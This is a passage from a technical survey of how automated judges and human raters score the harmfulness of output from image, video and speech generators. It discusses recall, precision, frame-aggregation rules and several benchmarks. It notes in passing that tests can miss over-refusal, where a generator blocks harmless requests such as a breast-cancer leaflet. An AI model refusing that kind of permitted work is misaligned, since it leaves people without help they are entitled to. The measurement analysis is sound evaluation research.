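Unsafe images tend to cluster on certain prompts, as noted earlier, and an average hides this. Friedrich and colleagues made 16 images for each of 256 prompts with one model. For 57% of the prompts none of the 16 was unsafe, for 40% some were, and for 2% all of them were. Schramowski and colleagues therefore gave I2P a second score, the expected maximum inappropriateness. If $b_{i,k}$ is 1 when image $k$ of prompt $i$ is unsafe, and each prompt has $K$ images, then

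$p_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} b_{i,k}$ and $E_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \in S_n} p_i\right]$,

where $S_n$ is a random set of $n$ prompts, with $n = 25$ in the original work. The researchers draw 25 prompts many times over, note the worst prompt's share of unsafe images each time, and average the results.

Suppose that 5% of a generator's prompts always give unsafe images and the rest never do. The average rate is 5%, but a draw of 25 prompts has a $1 - 0.95^{25}$, or 72%, chance of including at least one bad prompt, so the expected maximum is 0.72. A second generator that makes exactly one unsafe image in ten for every prompt has twice the average rate but an expected maximum of 0.10. The score is useful for finding generators with a few very bad prompts.

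The expected maximum is also very sensitive to false alarms, because taking a maximum selects the cases where the judge happens to make the most errors. Schramowski and colleagues estimated an error rate close to 9%. If a judge wrongly flagged 9% of harmless images at random, a generator that never makes a harmful image would have an expected maximum of about 0.30 with ten images per prompt.

#### Combining two judges

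Schramowski and colleagues, and later Meng and colleagues, combined Q16 with NudeNet and counted an image as unsafe if either one flagged it. This rule catches more harmful images but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose two judges each have 70% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. Both miss a harmful image $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$ of the time, so recall rises to 91%. The false-positive rate rises to 9.75%, because both judges pass a harmless image only $0.95 \times 0.95 = 90.25\%$ of the time.

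The combined rule has higher recall, but it can make the reported rate less accurate. If 100 of 1,000 images are harmful and one judge flags 70 of them plus 45 harmless ones, the benchmark reports 11.5%. This is close to the true 10% because the 30 harmful images the judge misses offset most of the 45 false positives. The combined rule flags 91 harmful images and about 88 harmless ones, so the benchmark reports 17.9%. A researcher who knows the judge's recall $R$ and false-positive rate $f$ can correct a reported rate $r$ with $(r - f)/(R - f)$, which gives 10% in both cases. That requires measuring $R$ and $f$ on images like the ones in the test, which few benchmarks do.

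Real judges do not make independent errors. Two programs that both rely on CLIP will tend to miss the same images, so adding the second raises recall less than a calculation assuming independence would suggest. NudeNet adds nothing to Q16's recall on violent images without nudity, but it still adds false alarms.

When several judges are combined, the strictest can also dominate the result. Friedrich and colleagues ran four judges over 7.94 million training images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.21% of them, ShieldGemma (from Google) 1.72%, the Stable Diffusion checker 2.43%, and LlamaGuard-3 (from Meta) 12.76%. They then discarded every image that any judge had flagged, which removed 14.7% of the images LlavaGuard had passed, almost entirely because of LlamaGuard-3.

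### Testing the judges against people

*UnsafeBench*, which Qu, Shen and colleagues published in 2024, is a benchmark for the judges that score images. It contains about 10,000 real and AI-generated images in 11 categories of harm, which people labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers tested five conventional classifiers and three judges based on general vision-language models. They concluded that none covered the range of harms well enough, and that classifiers trained on real photographs did worse on generated images, which differ in style and layout. This is a serious weakness in a judge used to score generated images.

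In October 2026, Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran a more recent test using their 1,500 human-rated images. They made the images by having a language model rewrite news captions into five kinds of harmful prompts and running these through five open generators with the external filters off. People judged 89.2% of the images from gore prompts to be violent and 46.0% of those from hate prompts to be hateful, compared with the 47.6% already mentioned for sexual prompts. Only 34.5% of the images from self-harm prompts showed self-harm, but 71.9% showed violence, so a judge that checked only for the intended harm would have missed most of the harmful content in those images.

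The researchers then compared three moderation tools with the human ratings: OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon's Rekognition and ShieldGemma. In the table, recall comes before precision, and even mild harm counts as unsafe.

| Harm | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 30.4% / 98.2% | 70.7% / 64.7% | 20.1% / 10.0% |
| Violence | 68.6% / 93.4% | 63.4% / 93.7% | 37.2% / 59.3% |
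| Self-harm | 14.9% / 93.3% | 64.9% / 17.5% | 58.5% / 9.4% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% / 3.5% | 6.8% / 100% | 56.0% / 22.4% |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% / 5.2% | 0% / 0% | 31.7% / 9.9% |

OpenAI's service was nearly always right when it flagged an image as sexual, but it missed about 70% of the sexual images, partly because the raters' "mild" grade includes merely suggestive poses. When the researchers counted mild images as safe, recall rose to only 44.4%.

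The choice of threshold explains only some of the failures. The researchers flagged an image when a tool's score was above 0.5. To measure performance across all thresholds, they also calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random harmful image gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For self-harm, OpenAI's value was 0.95 although its recall was only 14.9%, so its scores were informative and a lower threshold would have caught far more of these images. For stereotypes, all three tools had values between 0.46 and 0.49, so changing the threshold would not help.

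The comparison for hate and stereotypes is a little unfair because OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma have no category for either, so it uses each tool's highest score in any category. The results show what a platform relying on these tools would miss, but not how well a model trained for the purpose could do. Some of the hateful images also carried their message in text that the generator had misspelled or distorted, which is harder to recognise automatically.

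#### When a judge changes the ranking

Missing 70% of the harmful images would be tolerable in a comparison if the judge missed the same share for every generator. It doesn't. Here are the unsafe rates for sexual prompts, according to the raters, who saw 50 images from each generator, and according to OpenAI's service, which scored the full set:

| Generator | Human raters | OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|
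| FLUX.1-dev | 66.0% | 10.4% |
| AbsoluteReality | 54.0% | 45.8% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 36.0% | 10.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 32.0% | 10.6% |

FLUX.1-dev had the highest rate when people judged the images and tied for the lowest when the software did. With 50 images, each human figure has a margin of about plus or minus 13 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. But the gap between 66% and 10% is too large to be explained by chance. Perhaps FLUX.1-dev tends to make partly nude images that people consider sexual but the software doesn't flag, while AbsoluteReality, which its makers advertise for explicit content, makes images explicit enough for both to recognize.

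Giakoumoglou and colleagues treat the automatic figures as a lower bound on harm, which is reasonable given the tool's high precision. The human ratings do not support their claim, based on these figures, that community-made models such as AbsoluteReality are more prone to explicit content. The same problem appears with gore, where people found Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large the worst of the five generators, at 98%, but OpenAI's service ranked it fourth. The automatic figures cannot be used to rank the generators because they underestimate harm more for some than for others.

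### One set of images, four judges

*No Safe Dose*, from May 2026, tests whether unsafe training images cause unsafe output. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator repeatedly, changing only the training data. Each version made 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts chosen to elicit harm. LlavaGuard flagged 16.6% of the output when none of the training images were unsafe, and 26.4% when 9.6% of them were.

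The researchers had three other judges score the same images. These are the unsafe rates for four versions. "Filtered" means the researchers had removed every training image LlavaGuard flagged. SafeCLIP is a text encoder trained to ignore unsafe content.

| Version | LlavaGuard | LlamaGuard-3 | ShieldGemma | Stable Diffusion checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder, unfiltered | 20.6% | 11.0% | 22.9% | 12.0% |
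| Standard encoder, filtered | 16.6% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 9.2% |
| SafeCLIP, unfiltered | 13.0% | 6.2% | 14.4% | 7.9% |
| SafeCLIP, filtered | 9.6% | 3.9% | 11.1% | 5.9% |

For the filtered standard version, the rate is 9.2% or 19.3%, depending on the judge. Changing the judge made a larger difference than filtering the training data. Comparing ShieldGemma's rate for the safest version (11.1%) with LlamaGuard-3's rate for the least safe version (11.0%) would make the two versions look equally safe.

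The four versions rank in the same order in every column, though, which is much better evidence for the paper's claims than any single rate. The size of an improvement varies more between classifiers. Switching the filtered model to SafeCLIP cut the unsafe rate by 42% according to LlavaGuard, 58% according to LlamaGuard-3 and 36% according to the Stable Diffusion checker.

A judge's strictness can differ between training images and generated ones, so researchers can't simply adjust for it. LlamaGuard-3 flagged by far the most training images, but no judge flagged fewer generated ones. ShieldGemma flagged few training images and the most generated ones. Some of its high rate may be false alarms, since its precision on sexual images was only 10% in the test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues.

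Friedrich and colleagues found that about 1% of images from harmless prompts were flagged regardless of the training data, which they attribute to judge error. The error rate could be higher on the other prompts, because a prompt written to elicit violence will often yield a dark, tense picture with nothing harmful in it. Such errors could account for part of one of the paper's main findings, that a "floor" of unsafe output remains even after strict filtering of the training data. The researchers argue that the model combines harmless elements into harmful scenes. That is plausible, and the floor appears with all four judges, but only human ratings of the same images could show how much of it is real.

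Using several judges also guards against the bias that can come from scoring a safety method with a tool used to build it. Friedrich and colleagues filtered their training data with LlavaGuard and also used it as the main judge, so it is reassuring that the other three judges agreed. Meng and colleagues used NudeNet to screen the training images for their safety method, then reported that the method removed 94% of the nudity NudeNet could detect. The method may have learned to avoid what NudeNet detects while still producing nudity that NudeNet misses. Shin and colleagues chose their violence prompts by high Q16 scores and then measured success with Q16, so they may have selected some prompts on which Q16 tends to be wrong.

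### When a failed picture counts as safe

Blank images, like the garbled ones described earlier, distort the unsafe rate because a judge finds nothing harmful in them. If a filter blanked the image, the safe verdict is correct for what the viewer sees, but it doesn't show whether the model drew something harmful. Friedrich and colleagues saw an extreme case of failed images early in training, when their models produced only noise and LlavaGuard flagged none of it.

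Failed images can raise the unsafe rate as well as lower it, so a correction can't assume that they always lower it. After twice as much training, the version with filtered data had an unsafe rate of about 33%, which fell to about 16% by the end of training. The half-trained model had seen no more unsafe pictures than the finished one, so LlavaGuard probably misclassified malformed bodies as injured or naked ones. Fine-tuning a model for too long caused the same problem. Its images broke down into artifacts that the judge flagged, and the training had to be shortened to get a usable comparison.

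A weak model can also look safe because it cannot draw what the prompt asks for, even when its images are clear. In the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, AbsoluteReality, which is based on an old version of Stable Diffusion, produced self-harm in only 4% of its images for self-harm prompts, compared with 60% for FLUX.1-dev. On that category alone, it would look like the safest of the five models. Yet 72% of its images for the same prompts were violent, the same share as for FLUX.1-dev. It apparently drew blood and wounds but failed to show a person causing them.

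This confound makes it hard to tell whether image generators are getting less safe. Friedrich and colleagues ran their prompts through 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the unsafe rate rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Developers may have become less careful, but newer models also follow prompts better, and the researchers accept that this alone would raise the rate. The rise was steepest for hate and self-harm, while nudity stayed flat, which is consistent with developers filtering little besides nudity from the training data.

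One of their experiments supports the capability explanation. They fine-tuned their models on about 3,000 attractive images that none of the four judges had flagged, yet the unsafe rate of the cleanest model still rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It had learned nothing unsafe from those images, so the most likely cause is that it became better at drawing in general, including drawing harmful things it could previously only attempt. Tripling the number of parameters, by contrast, left the rate about the same.

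#### What quality scores can reveal

To show that a low unsafe rate doesn't come from broken images, researchers report quality scores next to it. The most common is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A standard image-recognition network converts each image in a real set and a generated set into a list of features, and FID compares the two clouds of points:

$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$

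The $\mu$ terms are the average features of the real and generated sets, and the $\Sigma$ terms describe how the features vary together. Tr adds up the diagonal of the matrix. A lower FID is better, and a model that produced only noise would have a very high FID. CLIP similarity covers a different failure, where an image is attractive but unrelated to the prompt. A third type of score, such as ImageReward, predicts which images people would prefer.

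In *No Safe Dose*, these scores give reasonable evidence that the model trained on filtered data is not safer merely because it draws badly. Its FID was 28.1 and its CLIP similarity 0.261, compared with 27.9 and 0.260 for the unfiltered model. Those scores are for ordinary COCO captions, and the two models were also almost level on the harm-seeking prompts. Most papers use only ordinary captions, which cannot detect a model that draws dogs well but fails at everything violent.

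FID also misses some damage. A version trained on 100,000 images had a slightly better FID on COCO captions than the version trained on 8 million. But on the harm-seeking prompts, its images were roughly twice as far from real ones by another measure, which uses a different recognition network. The researchers interpret this as a loss of variety.

Preference scores cannot replace human ratings of realism. Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared ImageReward and a similar score with such ratings and found practically no correlation (−0.01 and −0.09). People rated 63.3% of FLUX.1-dev's safe images as clearly realistic but only 30.9% of its harmful ones, while both automatic scores were mostly higher for the harmful prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had the highest ImageReward scores of any model for harmful prompts, but people rated only 1.7% of its harmful images as clearly realistic. An obvious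 fake can still humiliate the person it shows, but most of the danger of fabricated news pictures comes from their realism.

Shin and colleagues instead compared each image from the safer model with the one the original model made for the same prompt. They measured similarity as 1 minus LPIPS, a distance that approximates how different two images look to people, so higher values mean more similar images. Removing a harmful element must change the picture, which lowers a method's similarity score even when the method works as intended. The researchers therefore plot similarity against the share of safe images and look for methods that do better on both. In their results, larger changes did not always make images safer. The setting that changed images most, with a similarity of 0.32, gave safe results for 61% of violent prompts, while a gentler setting, with a similarity of 0.63, gave safe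 results for 75%.

None of these scores shows whether a particular harmless image resulted from a safeguard or from the generator's lack of skill, so they do not replace a separate count of failed images.

### What OpenAI's system cards report

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, covers the complete service with its filters on. A language model first checks each request and refuses those that break OpenAI's policy. A second model checks the text and any uploaded pictures before generation, and the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a later card, for ChatGPT Images 2.6, so the figures here are one version old.

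OpenAI tested the service with prompts that it designed to produce images against its policy. These are some of the results for the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst:

| Type of prompt | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
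| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The last column gives the unsafe rate, which is far below any rate in the tests of open models without filters. The card also reports results on the same prompts for the previous service, from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a comparison that many papers don't include. The older version showed unsafe images for 1.64% of the prompts, compared with 1.09% for the newer one, but OpenAI states that none of the differences in this column is statistically significant.

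The card doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but all the extremism percentages, for this model and the older one, are consistent with a set of 39. With 39 prompts, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate as high as 7%. The sexual content percentages are consistent with 193 prompts, in which case 0.52% would be a single image.

The other two columns are harder to interpret. OpenAI describes the middle one as unsafe generations that the service blocked, but it includes requests refused before any image existed, and nobody can know what those images would have shown. The first column has the capability problem again, since a safe image from a harmful prompt may mean that the model toned the scene down or that the prompt did not work. An automatic judge also assigns the labels, and OpenAI warns that they may contain errors. If the judge misses the same unsafe images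 as the model that does the blocking, the unsafe rate will come out too low.

The card has no score for over-refusal. Every prompt in the test was meant to produce something forbidden, and a higher share of blocked requests counts as better. Each new version could refuse more harmless requests, such as a breast-cancer leaflet or a battle scene for a history lesson, and these tables would not show it.

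The categories also fit poorly with the risks that OpenAI names. Its *Addendum to the GPT-4o system card* (2025), which introduced image generation inside ChatGPT, already listed the transformation of uploaded pictures as a new risk, and the 2.5 card identifies more convincing deepfakes as the main new danger. But fabricated or compromising pictures of real people, and requests that start from an uploaded image, appear in the results only under "Other", together with religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards. The service showed unsafe images for 1.64% of that group, and the results don't show how much of the group involved real people.

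OpenAI also tested whether an image generator that can draw legible text could deliver dangerous technical knowledge as a picture, a harm from use that most image benchmarks leave out. The testers took questions from OpenAI's existing language-model tests on biology and cybersecurity, had the generator draw its working and final answer in an image, and graded the answer. The models stayed below OpenAI's "High" risk threshold in both fields, but the company applies its biological safeguards anyway. It says the filter for such images performs about as well as the one for text, but does not publish the recall or precision of either.

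## Scoring video and sound

The simplest way to score a video is to run an image classifier on its frames. The benchmark then needs one rule for choosing frames and another for combining their verdicts, and both can greatly change the unsafe rate. Scoring frames separately also misses harm that appears only when they play in order. Similarly, scoring audio from a transcript misses whose voice it is and any sounds other than speech.

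### Combining the frames

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *VBench++*, added a safety score to a benchmark that mostly measures video quality. They run NudeNet, Q16 and Stable Diffusion's safety checker on the frames and count a frame as unsafe if any of the three flags it. The whole video counts as unsafe if more than half of its frames do. If $b_t$ is 1 for an unsafe frame and 0 for a safe one, and the video has $T$ frames, the condition is

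$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} b_t > \frac{1}{2}$.

A ten-second clip with three seconds of violence passes because 30% of its frames are violent, while a five-second clip with the same three seconds fails because the share is 60%. A generator could therefore get a better score by making longer videos, even if viewers saw just as much violence. The problem was smaller when Huang and colleagues wrote the rule, because generated videos then usually lasted about two seconds and a violent scene would often fill the whole clip.

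The opposite rule counts a video as unsafe if any frame is unsafe ($\max_t b_t = 1$). It catches the three violent seconds but, like the any-view rule for 3D objects, produces more false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames and its errors are independent, the rule would wrongly flag about 10% of harmless clips when checking ten frames, and about 55% when checking 80 (ten seconds at eight frames per second). Errors tend to cluster on neighbouring frames, as they do on neighbouring views. For example, a classifier that mistakes a red scarf for blood will probably do so in most of the frames that show the scarf. This clustering lowers these false-alarm rates but also weakens the main advantage of the majority rule.

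A benchmark could instead require a few flagged frames in a row. The table compares the three rules on two ten-second clips, one harmless and one with three seconds of violence. It assumes that the judge checks one frame per second, flags 80% of violent frames and 1% of harmless ones, and makes independent errors.

| Rule | Chance of flagging the violent clip | Chance of flagging the harmless clip |
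|---|---|---|
| More than half the frames | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Any frame | 99% | 10% |
| Two frames in a row | 77% | 0.1% |

The last rule is a reasonable compromise for harm that lasts a few seconds, though it would miss a single shocking frame. The sampling rate also limits what any rule can catch, because the judge is given only the sampled frames. At one frame per second, a half-second shot has only an even chance of appearing in the sample.

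Huang and colleagues reasoned that text filters can already stop openly violent or sexual requests, so the 90 safety prompts in *VBench++* sound harmless. They used GPT-4 to help write prompts for the seven I2P categories and checked the results by hand. The six video models' safety scores, where higher is safer, ranged from 41.2% for ModelScope to 54.3% for VideoCrafter 2.0. All six scores correspond to whole numbers out of 900, as they would if the score were the share of safe videos among ten for each prompt. If so, between 46% and 59% of each model's videos were unsafe.

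That rate is surprisingly high for harmless-sounding prompts, and some of it is probably false alarms, since a frame fails if any one of the three classifiers flags it. In the human check, annotators compared two groups of videos at a time and chose the safer group. Their choices can confirm that the score ranks the models correctly, but not how many of the videos were harmful, because one group can be safer than another even when both are mild.

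### Harm that no single frame shows

Shuffling a video's frames doesn't change the verdict under either the majority rule or the any-frame rule, so neither can detect harm that depends on the order of the frames. *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of harm a separate category. One of its prompts asks for a Times Square billboard that shows the first half of an obscenity and then the second half. In another, a white man eating a burger turns into a pig. A single frame from either video could look harmless.

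The published benchmark has four categories divided into 14 aspects, although the preprint lists 12. The first three categories resemble those of the image benchmarks: disturbing or sexual content, legal matters such as copyright and the use of public figures, and harm to society through crime or misinformation. The fourth, temporal risk, has three aspects. Innocent-looking actions may be harmful in sequence, one thing may turn into another, or separate elements such as subtitles may combine into a harmful message.

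The full set has 5,151 prompts. The researchers took or adapted 2,841 of them from existing collections, chiefly VidProM, which contains real requests to video generators. GPT-4 wrote another 1,558, and the remaining 752 came from methods for evading filters. To limit the cost, they tested nine models on a subset of 689 prompts and made one video for each prompt with each model. Some aspects have very few prompts in this subset. The copyright percentages mostly fit a set of 21 prompts, so a single video would change a model's rate by nearly five points.

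Miao and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. It received one frame per second, all together, along with a definition of the harm and the original prompt, and an instruction to judge the frames rather than the prompt. It then gave the video a score from 0 to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as unsafe. Because it saw the frames together, it could in principle follow a sequence, which a frame-by-frame classifier can't do. Sixty volunteers also watched the full videos, with at least three rating each one. These are the average unsafe rates over the 14 aspects:

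| Model | GPT-4o | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora | 58.0% | 61.9% |
| Pika | 48.6% | 51.2% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 47.5% | 50.5% |
| Ying | 40.8% | 41.3% |
| Luma | 33.8% | 39.1% |
| Gen-3 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Vidu | 36.2% | 35.2% |
| Kling | 30.0% | 27.2% |
| Open-Sora-Plan | 22.3% | 18.9% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns except for Luma, which is much closer agreement than the image judges achieved in the tests by Giakoumoglou and colleagues. The agreement is weaker for individual aspects. The correlation between GPT-4o and the volunteers was above 0.75 for ten of the 14 aspects. It was highest for public figures (0.896) and lowest for harmful messages that emerge from separate elements (0.627).

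GPT-4o flagged more videos for this last kind of harm than the volunteers did, for each of the nine models. For Pika, it flagged 43.1% and the volunteers 18.1%. Miao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may not fully understand this kind of harm, but that would probably lead it to miss such videos. GPT-4o could also read the prompt, so it may have inferred the harm from there even when the generator had failed to show it.

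GPT-4o erred in the opposite direction on gore, flagging fewer videos than the volunteers did for every model. For Vidu, it flagged about half as many (14.8% compared with 31.1%). The volunteers may have noticed brief injuries that fell between the sampled frames, or GPT-4o may have a higher threshold for flagging blood. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average over 14 aspects, which helps explain why the columns in the table are so close.

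The gore result is also relevant to whether sampling one frame per second is enough. Miao and colleagues argue that it is, because the generators they tested produced only gradual changes, and they cite the high overall correlation as support. Their argument would not apply to a generator that cuts quickly between shots.

The ranking needs careful reading because it compares systems that have built-in filters with models that have none. The filters of Gen-3 and Stable Video Diffusion caught nearly all the pornographic prompts, and both scored 0% on that aspect. Open-Sora has no such filter, and the volunteers judged 44.7% of its videos on that aspect to be pornographic. Open-Sora-Plan also lacks a filter, yet it had the lowest average. Miao and colleagues attribute this largely to its poor rendering. Many of its public figures were unrecognisable, and it never produced a clear trademark,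 so its copyright rate was zero. Its low average is therefore weak evidence of a safer design.

They use the same reasoning for temporal risk, where Pika, Ying and Vidu scored higher than the other commercial models. They think these three are better at continuous movement and transformations, while the others fail to produce the harmful sequence at all. Skill may explain part of the difference but probably not all of it, because the volunteers found the highest rates of harmful series of actions (67.3%) and harmful transformations (94.3%) in the unfiltered Open-Sora.

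### Starting from a picture

Many video generators let users supply the first frame and describe what should happen next. A harmless picture and a harmless sentence can together produce a harmful video. For example, a user could upload a picture of two rival presidential candidates and ask the generator to make them hug. Neither input would trigger a filter, but the video would show a meeting that never took place.

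*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 392 pairs of a picture and a text prompt, in ten categories including self-harm, misinformation and animal cruelty. The researchers used GPT-4 to write captions for pictures that might suit each category, then used CLIP to find matching pictures in a collection drawn from image datasets, web searches and YouTube videos. People removed the unsuitable ones. GPT-4o wrote a prompt to turn each remaining picture into a harmful video, and the researchers revised the prompts by hand. Violence, discrimination and illegal activities usually involve at least two people, so for these categories the researchers also cut people out of separate photographs and pasted them onto a shared background.

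In some pairs, the prompt or the picture is harmful on its own. One sample prompt asks for one person to stab another, which a text filter could recognise without seeing the picture. Ma and colleagues themselves count only seven of nine illustrated examples as having both a harmless prompt and a harmless picture.

They tested three open models and two commercial ones, Gen-3 Turbo and Kling, which kept their own filters on and rejected some requests. GPT-4o looked at several frames from each video and gave it an unsafety score. A second model scored quality, including how well the video followed the prompt. The averages over the ten categories were:

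| Model | Unsafety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| I2VGen-XL | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Kling | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| Gen-3 Turbo | 17.1 | 46.9 |

These unsafety figures are average scores, while *T2VSafetyBench* reports the share of videos above a threshold, so results from the two benchmarks are not comparable. For example, if every video scored 40 out of 100, the average would be 40 but the share above 50 would be zero. The paper also describes Gen-3 Turbo's unsafety score as 27.4% lower than CogVideoX's, but the gap is 27.4 points, a reduction of about 62%.

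Ma and colleagues did not report checking their own scores against human judgments. They rely on the agreement Miao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and people on videos made from text alone. A judge might do worse when the harm depends on recognising who is in a supplied photograph.

The results vary widely between categories. CogVideoX scored 70.8 for self-harm but only 19.7 for hate and discrimination. Ma and colleagues doubted that current models could follow subtle cues such as expressions, so they wrote the hate prompts around explicit gestures and actions. All five models still scored fairly low in this category, and their failure to depict what the prompt asks for may again be part of the reason.

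The researchers see a trade-off between safety and quality. Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest unsafety score, but it struggled with an ordinary request for a dancing woman. Its quality score for violent prompts was 23.2, less than half of CogVideoX's 54.2. Filters could explain part of this, since blocked requests would lower both scores if they were counted as zero. The trade-off also doesn't always hold, because Kling was both safer than I2VGen-XL and better in quality.

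Both benchmarks tested the same version of Open-Sora-Plan. It was the safest of nine models when it generated video from text alone, but it scored worse than both commercial models when given a first frame. The frame may have supplied recognisable people and objects that the model couldn't draw by itself, but the benchmarks' prompts and scoring differ too much to confirm this. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to the generators available when the paper appeared in June 2026.

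Ma and colleagues then tested two input filters, LlamaGuard on the prompts and LlavaGuard on the first frames. The filters did best on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, and failed about 80% of the time in the other seven categories. Even for self-harm, the text filter stopped only 35% of the prompts, and it stopped none of the misinformation prompts.

This poor result is largely due to the design, since the researchers chose pairs whose halves would each look harmless alone. They did not test the more natural defences, which are a filter that reads the prompt and picture together and one that checks the finished video. The filter test also included no harmless pairs, so it can't measure over-refusal. The paper does contain a good model for harmless pairs, similar to the prompt pairs in *PromptSafe*. A picture of hands beside a knife is harmless with a prompt about chopping vegetables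 but harmful with one about self-injury.

### When a text-to-speech system reads abuse aloud

All three video benchmarks judge only the pictures. Some newer video generators also produce sound, and a soundtrack could contain a threat or a politician's cloned voice even if every frame looked harmless. A judge that reads a transcript can assess only the words, but speech can also be harmful because of whose voice it imitates, and a clip can contain harmful sounds that aren't speech, such as sexual noises.

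The simplest test of the words is to give a text-to-speech system abusive text and see whether it reads the text aloud. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with five systems, trying each sentence ten times. Two were conventional, Google's text-to-speech service and IndexTTS, and three were language models that can produce speech. The test sentences included 413 hateful English comments, mostly from YouTube and Reddit, and 881 Chinese social media posts.

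The researchers measured the share of all attempts that a system refused and the share of sentences that it refused all ten times. They also scored the toxicity of the speech from 0 to 1 by running a text classifier on a transcript. Each cell below gives these three values in that order.

| System | English comments | Chinese posts |
|---|---|---|
| Google TTS and IndexTTS | 0% / 0% / 0.8 | 0% / 0% / 0.8 |
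| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 87.0% / 80.1% / 0.05 | 36.1% / 6.3% / 0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 42.8% / 13.6% / 0.40 | 0% / 0% / 0.54 |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 9.9% / 9.2% / 0.54 | 2.4% / 0.1% / 0.37 |

The conventional systems read everything aloud. For the others, the gap between the first two figures shows how consistently they refused. GPT-4o-mini-tts refused 42.8% of attempts on the English comments, but it refused only 13.6% of the comments every time, so for the other 86.4% at least one attempt in ten succeeded. It refused no attempts in Chinese. Chen and colleagues think developers have more English material for safety training. They also note that GPT-4o-mini-tts is a version of GPT-4o-mini-audio specialised for reading text aloud, and suggest that this specialisation weakened its safeguards.

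A system can have a low refusal rate without reading out the abuse. Qwen-omni-turbo refused just 2.4% of attempts on the Chinese posts, yet its speech scored 0.37 for toxicity, less than half the score of the conventional systems on the same posts. It probably often said something other than the text, although errors in the transcripts could also lower the score. The researchers identified refusals by the opening phrases each system typically used, so they would count an unusually worded refusal as compliance.

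A larger weakness is that Chen and colleagues' toxicity score uses only the transcript. It measures whether the words are recognizable, so a furious reading and a flat one get the same result. Yet the paper argues that spoken abuse deserves separate study because tone, emphasis and pacing make it more credible and more emotionally powerful than text.

It's also debatable how often a text-to-speech system should refuse. A blind person may rely on one to read an abusive message they received, and a novel or a court record may contain slurs. The test includes no harmless uses like these.

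### Voices and combinations

Some speech is harmful only because of who seems to be speaking. A sentence about a new tax may be ordinary political talk in an unknown voice and disinformation in a clone of the finance minister's voice, though the transcript is the same in both cases.

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) introduced AudioSafetyBench, which tests whether judges and filters can detect such combinations. It doesn't test generators directly. The researchers based their list of harms on the policies of more than 20 platforms for podcasts, calls, messaging and live streaming. They used voice cloning and speech synthesis to make clips in which a child's or a celebrity's voice says something harmful, and collected harmful non-speech sounds from public recordings and sound-effect libraries. The English set has 13,535 clips.

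Results come in three splits. The speech split contains combinations of voice and content, while the non-speech split contains sounds such as gunfire, screams and forced entry. The third split, named after the voice-generation company ElevenLabs, contains more realistic examples of voice-generator misuse. The dataset also includes many hard negatives, such as a siren in a film or a sensitive word in a history lesson. The English speech data has 4,275 unsafe clips and 4,275 hard negatives.

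For the speech split, a judge has to say whether the speaker is a child, a named celebrity or somebody unknown, and also whether the words are safe. The combined score counts a clip as correct only if both answers are right. Kang and colleagues compared general audio models with AudioGuard, their own filter:

| Judge | Words correct | Voice correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 93.4% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
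| GPT-Audio | 84.6% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 82.4% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| AudioGuard | 93.6% | 83.2% | 83.2% |

Gemini 3 assessed the words almost as well as AudioGuard did but usually got the speaker wrong. A benchmark that scored only transcripts would have given the two similar scores.

AudioGuard handles the two problems separately. One part listens to the recording and scores cues such as a child's voice or gunfire. The other transcribes the speech and scores the text for each kind of harmful content. A rule then combines them. If $s_k$ is the score for a cue and $c_\ell$ is the score for a kind of content, the rule applies when

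$s_k \ge \tau_k$ and $c_\ell \ge \tau_\ell$,

where each $\tau$ is a threshold. A rule for sexual content in a child's voice would leave alone both a child telling a story and an adult talking about contraception. The disadvantage is that either part can cause a miss. If the first part recognises 80% of children's voices and the second recognises 90% of sexual content, with independent errors, the rule catches 72% of the clips that contain both. The thresholds also matter a great deal. With every threshold at 0.5, AudioGuard's average accuracy over the three splits was 86.6%, but it fell to 35.8% at 0.1 and 40.4% at 0.9.

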